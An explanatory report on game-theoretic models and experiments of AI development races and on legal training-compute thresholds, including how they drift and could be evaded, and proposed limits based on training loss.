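Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people to play companies racing to develop a technology. The 340 people who completed the experiment played online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

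The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a risk of 5%, 30% or 45%.

Fernández Domingos and Han first analysed a simpler game in which each player is either safe or unsafe for the whole race. These are the expected payoffs in points:

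| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The maximum risk determines which game the players face. Below about 13%, there is no dilemma, because both do better if both are unsafe. Between 13% and 51.5%, both would do better if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe, as in a prisoner's dilemma. From 51.5% to 92.1%, both being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the size of the harm determines the game in the same way.

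In this simple game, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should make safe play much more attractive. At 60%, a player should play safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. Yet from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, compared with 64% when the maximum risk was 10%. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

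The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han found this after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that it does not prove that one move caused the next. But it fits the matching that people showed in the gift experiment.

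The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

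In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same race. Models that played unsafely equally often could still respond quite differently to risk and to their rivals. Some could recite the rules but not keep track of the race, and changing the required answer format could change their moves. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players, at least until researchers have checked that the models understand the game.

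Players had only two options in each round, so the experiment does not test choices of degree directly. But they could cheat slightly over a whole race. Suppose one player is always safe and the other is unsafe in one round out of nine. The unsafe player finishes half a step ahead and wins the entire prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, and their expected payoff is about 99 points instead of 59. So always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other's moves. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han considered is to start safe and then copy the rival.

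## A 2026 model of firms that choose how fast to develop AI

The players in that race had two options in each round, but real developers can go at any speed and change it at any time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with this freedom and examines when they would slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. In the model, the firms race if the danger is small and can keep to a safe speed if it is large. If the danger is in between, they may do either, and a firm that slows down alone can end up worse off.

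### Two firms and a moving danger line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time adds 2. The frontier is the capability of the leading firm.

The model also has a safety level, which stands for progress in safety research or in society's preparedness and rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below this level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead. If firms pause while the frontier is above the safety level, the risk continues until the safety level catches up.

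Before a disaster, each firm earns profits at the rate

e^(αA(own) − βA(rival)), with α greater than β and both above zero

In the paper's main example, α is 2 and β is 1. One more unit of a firm's own capability then multiplies its profits by about 7.4, and one more unit of its rival's divides them by about 2.7. If both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profits grow to about 2.7 times their previous level. These firms gain from racing together, unlike the identical developers in the earlier worked example, who gained nothing, so their only joint reason to hold back is the fear of disaster.

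A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms don't consider harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they did.

### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose both firms start exactly on the safety level. They can pace, which here means going at speed g for ever, so that the frontier never crosses the line. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β). With a discount rate r of 3 and a safety speed g of 0.5, each unit of current profit is worth

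1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the frontier pulls away from safety and a disaster is certain to come eventually. The hazard rises along the way, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, changing one. In the example it is 0.9, and racing is worth

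1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard) = 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.345

Both firms would therefore rather pace together than race together.

### Three regions

When both firms race, their profits grow faster than when both pace. The difference is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is lower than that, the extra growth outweighs the danger. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, so in that case an understanding to pace forever cannot last.

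A firm thinking of slowing down alone faces a different calculation. Its rival goes on racing either way, so the firm gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits, or 1 in the example, and gets no relief from competition in return. These two figures are the cutoffs between the regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
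| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The middle region is a stag hunt. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it widens as a rival's progress does more harm. The example, at 0.9, lies inside this region.

Fudenberg and Koh show why it is hard to slow down first, using the example of a firm that is on the safety level and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the firm slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Against a rival that always races, the firm must then start racing again, and this plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, because the short safe spell does not make up for the lost lead. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, slowing down would be worth about 0.370. The firm's best choice therefore depends on what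 it expects its rival to do after catching up.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows, because the safe period is worth more than the lead, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.3 and 0.6, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would fall in the region where only pacing survives. Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race.

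### Repairing a breach

In the earlier worked example, matching a small breach raised the working ceiling. The firms here can match a breach and still return to the original limit, because the safety level does not move when a firm exceeds it. Their pacing strategies depend only on the current positions of the firms and the safety level. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a leader only slightly above the safety level waits. Once the firms are even, both wait for the safety level to reach them and then resume pacing.

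If the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the line, and one firm is somehow 0.02 above it while the other is still on it, the leader stops and its rival catches up in 0.02 units of time. By then, safety has covered half the distance, and both firms wait another 0.02 units for it to cover the rest.

This works only for small breaches. If the leader is more than about 0.043 ahead of both safety and its rival, it does better to race forever than to stay exposed to the hazard while it waits for the rival to catch up. Two firms that are level give up waiting once they are about 0.062 above the danger line, a distance they would cover in an eighth of a time unit by racing. Firms that agree to slow down only once they are well past the line may therefore no longer want to when they get there.

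Firms can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger, a threat to race forever if either firm stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. As before, though, both firms would gain by not carrying it out.

### Hidden progress

All this assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders do not know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no risk.

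A firm that cheats can now race for L units of time before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps after the rival starts racing too. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

The result for the middle region requires a hazard that stays below the upper cutoff however far ahead the frontier gets. The hazard in the main example rises without limit, so it does not qualify, but a constant hazard of 0.9 does. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard together reduce their value at 3.9, a net decline of 2.4. Once the rival races, the net decline is 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

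(1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9 ≈ 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L)

With no lag this is 0.345, the value of joint racing. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. At that point the cheat's lead is 0.30, which makes its profits 36% higher than if the two were level. The tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the danger falls:

| Constant hazard above the line | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
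|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

The example shows how the lag matters, but its lags can't be converted into realistic figures in months. If the firms discounted profits at 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit of time would make each unit 30 years long and the tolerable lag 18 years. A firm racing at full speed against a paused rival would then take 30 years to raise its profits 7.4-fold, which is far too slow for AI.

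The effect of secrecy is clearest if neither firm can ever see the other. With a hazard of 0.9, and each firm committed either to pacing or to racing, the payoffs to the first firm are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Firm races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If they can quickly observe each other's choices, the game becomes a stag hunt, because a firm that cheats gets a payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.417 when its rival responds at once.

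Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. They assume that undeployed models are harmless, which is doubtful because developers use new models internally before releasing them. If such models are dangerous from the start, cheating is less attractive because the risk comes before the profit, but the danger also begins before the rival can see it.

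More transparency does not always help. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because the first firm to stop may wait a long time for the other to follow.

They then let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. If news arrives somewhat faster, they can't, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping together becomes possible again when the average delay falls below about 0.56, because a firm can then risk stopping first. In this example, an inspection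 system that shortened the delay from three units to one would make stopping together impossible.

### Why the firms use only three speeds

Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* may choose any speed, but the racing and pacing strategies use only full speed, a stop and the speed of safety. In the earlier worked example, the penalty for speed rose increasingly steeply, which made intermediate speeds attractive. Here speed has no direct penalty, and each extra unit of it changes a firm's prospects by the same amount. A firm that wants to go faster therefore goes as fast as it can, and one that wants to slow down stops. The speed of safety is an exception only because it keeps the frontier on the line where risk begins.

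The firms in the model never have to bargain over a number, because they can all see the safety level, which marks where danger begins and is the obvious place to set the limit. Nobody can measure that level for real AI development, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where danger began.

Even if both firms wanted to pace, different estimates of the safety level could keep one of them racing. Suppose one firm's estimate is 0.2 higher than the other's, the hazard is 0.9, and each firm follows the pacing strategy by its own estimate. The more cautious firm falls behind and races to catch up. When it draws level, it believes that both firms are 0.2 past the safety level. Waiting stops being worthwhile at 0.062 past that level, so the firm keeps racing.

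The model also rules out intermediate choices by assuming that the hazard never rises at an increasing rate above the safety level. If it did, a little risk could be worth taking. For example, if the hazard were 10 times the square of the distance above the safety level, two firms with the example's profits would do best to stay about 0.13 above it. Two firms whose profits grew 50% faster from joint progress would prefer about 0.20. One firm of each kind would have to negotiate, which is the bargaining problem Fearon described.

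Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does find an intermediate answer. In the model, three AI companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing companies get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, so they are not forecasts.

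The required cut in the research share is much larger than the two durations suggest. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months, because installed computing power keeps doubling every six months and research gains less than proportionally from more of it. A 69-month period requires a share of about 0.06% by Gan's formula, so a limit on research shares would have to be close to a ban to have the intended effect. A company that adopted the lower share alone would achieve much less, since its rivals would slow only part of the way.

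### Earlier models

Formal models of AI races have allowed choices of degree from the beginning. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level, so every precaution slows a team down. Greater hostility between teams always raises the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does too.

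Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. One case has two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. Under the paper's formulas, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

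This seems to contradict the finding that hidden progress undermines restraint. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They can use information about their rivals to judge how much they need to cut corners, but not to respond to cheating later. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond later, and that threat deters cheating. Which result applies to AI depends on whether a rival would have time to respond before a lead became decisive.

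*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. A state that is behind generally waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. A state that is close behind in an intense rivalry cuts corners on safety. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by taking more risks with it.

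The same thing can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a technical advance cuts a constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.45, the example moves from the middle region to the one where pacing cannot last. Firms that might have paced safely for ever now race until a disaster occurs. A faster rise in the safety level instead makes pacing easier, so it matters what kind of safety progress researchers make.

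### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. A state that pauses can still win later, and its win would be completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. Which choice is better depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

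In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, it is an equilibrium for both states to race and also for both to pause. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. These thresholds assume the lowest level of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates. The three ranges correspond closely to the three regions in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

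Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. This happens, for example, if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good and the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader pauses because it has little need for a further advantage, and the laggard races because it is unlikely to win otherwise.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states see the danger as growing. These show concern, but not that any government judges the danger to be above the threshold.

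Roussel and colleagues assume that states have only two options. They defend this as closer to how governments decide and leave a middle option to future work, but the assumption affects their conclusion. Suppose the states are equal and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If both pause, each can expect a payoff of 0.50. A state that breaks the moratorium by accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe gets only 0.45, so the moratorium is stable if that is the only alternative. But a state that accepts a 5% risk gets 0.53. The smaller breach leaves the state better off than pausing because a slight edge greatly improves its chance of winning an even race.

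If states can choose any level of safety, a moratorium between equals is stable only if a catastrophe is at least four times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times. If it is only twice as bad, each state keeps cutting safety a little more than the other until both accept a 40% risk, far more than the 15% that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the states can't respond to each other's cuts, so nothing deters either from making the first small cut.

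## Legal thresholds for training compute

In the formal models, each side chooses a number for its speed or level of safety. Nobody can measure such a number at a real company, so lawmakers who wanted to single out the most advanced AI models used training compute, which they could measure. European law uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26. Developers that cross these thresholds have to test their models, publish safety documents or report accidents, but the laws don't limit how much compute they use.

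### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. For most language models,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.) A model with a trillion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. The hardware gives another estimate. If an AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for a leading chip of 2023, then 30,000 of them take 96 days to reach 10^26 and less than ten days to reach 10^25. A regulator could check a developer's figure against its chips and its calendar.

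Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 came from four different companies, were about equally capable and had used similar amounts of compute. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small companies. Other possible measures, such as a model's number of users, are available only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

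### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Rule | Training operations | Further test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft |
| US executive order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government |
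| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | The heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027) | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

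The European figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite being above the figure, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the figure if it considers that model just as capable. The Commission can also change the figure without new legislation. It may order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but only because of the model's risk, not its operation count.

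Under SB 53, a large developer that has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework. But it must report new models and safety incidents only for models above that threshold. If a company's most capable model falls just below the threshold, the law does not require the company to report an accident involving that model.

The American rules have changed quickly. President Trump revoked the executive order when he returned to office in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued that month, also used 10^26 to define "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but the new administration abandoned it within months. In 2026 New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, replacing a test based on training cost with SB 53's revenue test.

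Some proposals would attach stricter requirements to a threshold. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as transparency measures, reasoning that the risks were then too unclear for stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he called for a qualified third party to test all models above a compute threshold, and for the government to be able to block a model's release if the results were bad enough. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would carry over much of the California and New York approach and add an emergency shutdown power. However, the blogger thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very high revenue and AI spending.

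Even the stricter proposals leave a developer free to train the largest model it can afford. The existing laws are therefore shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, as restraints on the speed of development, though they may do some good by making risks visible.

### Where the figures came from

The European Commission explained in December 2023 that a threshold of 10^25 operations would capture the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Europe's negotiators had set the threshold just below the existing frontier. President Biden's executive order, signed about six weeks earlier, set its general threshold above every known model. This was reasonable for an early-warning system, but a cap at the same level would not have restrained anyone at the time.

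Neither number marks a level of compute known to be dangerous. Both are powers of ten, which stand out in the way Schelling described. Someone who thinks 10^26 is too high will usually propose 10^25 rather than 4 × 10^25, so the most obvious compromise is a tenfold cut.

Early forecasts suggested that these thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The number of new models covered would be steadier, at about 14 to 16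 a year.

### How a fixed number drifts

A fixed threshold also misses more models over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that a newer model needs about one-sixth of the compute to reach the score of a model from a year earlier.

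If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, because 6 × 6 = 36. Slower and faster rates give these results:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
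| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

A tenfold cut in the threshold sounds drastic, but at the middle rate it would make up for only 15 months of progress.

By the same arithmetic, if efficiency has risen sixfold a year since Biden signed the order in October 2023, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model built with 2023 methods using about 4 × 10^23 operations. A model trained today with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, would match one trained with 2023 methods and about 130 times the threshold. These figures are rough because efficiency gains differ between tasks and some new methods help only very large models. They also depend on training compute figures that developers mostly keep secret. If outsiders overestimate how much compute recent models used, they underestimate how fast efficiency is rising.

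As budgets grow, more models cross the threshold, including ones that are no longer remarkable, while better methods let new and possibly dangerous capabilities appear below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Transformer's 2024 essay acknowledged this dispute but left it unresolved, because thresholds were meant to catch dangerous capabilities when they first emerged, probably in the largest models.

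### Anthropic's disclosure

That expectation looked much weaker after 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was mainly a response to an OpenAI proposal to base limits on training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its compute figures were directly relevant to existing law.

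Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. An online essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, had similarly attributed perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan added that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

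Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. But the legal thresholds cover only the operations that went into a particular model and exclude the experiments its developer ran to learn how to train it.

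The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss highly capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. As AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, capability could rise faster even if training runs hardly grow.

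McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. An analyst who assumes that a better model must have used more compute will overestimate every model from an unusually efficient developer. The Americans made a comparable mistake when they assumed that Soviet test sites had the same geology as Nevada. To verify training compute, a regulator would need the developer's own records, which AI companies usually keep secret from competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

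SB 53 could still apply to Anthropic after the disclosure, because only "most" of its models fall below the threshold, and a developer with even one model above it must write a safety framework. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Anthropic has not said how many of its models fall below that level, although McCandlish expects a threshold there to cover more of them.

The moving threshold that Kumar and Manning examined would not necessarily have worked better. If the largest training run used 10^27 operations, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would still fall below it. A threshold tied to the largest training run is a poor way to identify a very capable model from a developer that uses compute efficiently.

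### Staying below the threshold on purpose

Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models below 10^26 to avoid regulation. A developer that wanted to stay below that limit would have several options, and how well they worked would depend on how the law counts training compute.

The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to split the training. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, declare it finished, and then use another 9 × 10^25 to improve it. SB 53 prevents this by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, which in this case gives 1.8 × 10^26. The EU AI Act also counts training cumulatively. It is harder to decide how to treat ten specialised models of 2 × 10^25 operations each, sold as a single product that sends each question to the right model. Training all ten takes twice the American threshold of 10^26, but each model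 uses only a fifth of it.

A developer can also train a large model for its own use and then train a smaller one on the large model's answers, which is called distillation. Training the smaller model may use little compute, even though it picks up much of what the large one learned. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

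The largest gap in training-compute thresholds is compute used after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem before answering, and they generally do better with more time. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations uses a hundred times as much compute on each question as its predecessor did, its abilities may improve greatly while its training total stays the same. The total also doesn't account for better tools or better ways of organising teams of AI agents. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from the move to reasoning models and from training done after the first, traditionally largest stage, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

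Transformer's essay suggested counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning, or even on answering questions. Reinforcement learning is easy to add, and SB 53 already includes it. Compute spent on answering questions is harder to add because the total depends on how customers use the model and keeps growing after release. A regulator could instead limit the compute per question, but customers could get around the limit by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer.

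Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the compute of a whole company instead of a single model. The limit would apply to all compute used to improve AI capabilities, including experiments, but would exempt some safety research and product work. It would therefore cover the research compute that Kaplan considers so important. Because the exemption for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel capability research, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little. They note that the definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does. Unlike the thresholds in current law, their limit would be an actual restraint, so negotiators would have to agree on both the number and what it measures.

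### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds meant them to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which models are dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends this use. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine whether any safeguards were needed. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

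If a harmless model crosses the threshold under such a scheme, its developer has to do some testing, whereas a cap set at the same number would force the developer to abandon the model. Transformer argued that testing every new model for dangerous abilities instead would waste effort on thousands of harmless ones and ruin many start-ups. It also said a company was very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret training run and lie to the government about it. That is a good answer to worries about fraud, but a company that can reach the frontier with 5 × 10^25 operations does not need to lie. The threshold would miss its model, which could do great harm if it is dangerous.

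Developers also have little reason to evade a threshold that triggers only light duties. Publishing a safety framework is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. If crossing the threshold meant months of testing and a possible ban, as it might under Amodei's proposal, developers would have much more reason to stay just below it. Navies in the 1920s had a similar incentive to build 10,000-ton cruisers.

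When Anthropic backed SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point. In its June 2026 framework for governments, it proposed a lower threshold combined with a test of company size (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly have an independent evaluator examine their models. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between 10^25 and 10^26.

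A developer has to meet both parts of the test. A company with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. A giant company would also be exempt if it kept all its models under 10^25 operations. The spending test would not exempt a rich developer that has no customers yet, whereas California's revenue test would. But because the spending test can only exempt developers, it cannot compensate for a compute threshold that has become too high.

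Anthropic recognises that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might eventually make sense. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the agency would have to lower the compute threshold from 10^25 to about 1.7 × 10^24 at the first review and 2.8 × 10^23 at the second, which is slightly less than the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Many universities and small companies would then be over the compute threshold, and whether the law covered a developer would depend almost entirely on the revenue and spending tests.

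## Proposed limits on training loss and capability scores

Limiting a property of the trained model, instead of the compute used to train it, would avoid the drift that weakens compute thresholds. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic replied that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit and that a capability test score should count too.

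### How to calculate loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average, the loss, is 0.80. If a better model raises the third probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.63.

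Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why loss is also called log-perplexity. The first model has a perplexity of 2.2, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible because writers are not fully predictable.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The percentages below convert each loss into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

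| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a training loss, perhaps combined with other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone they set. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

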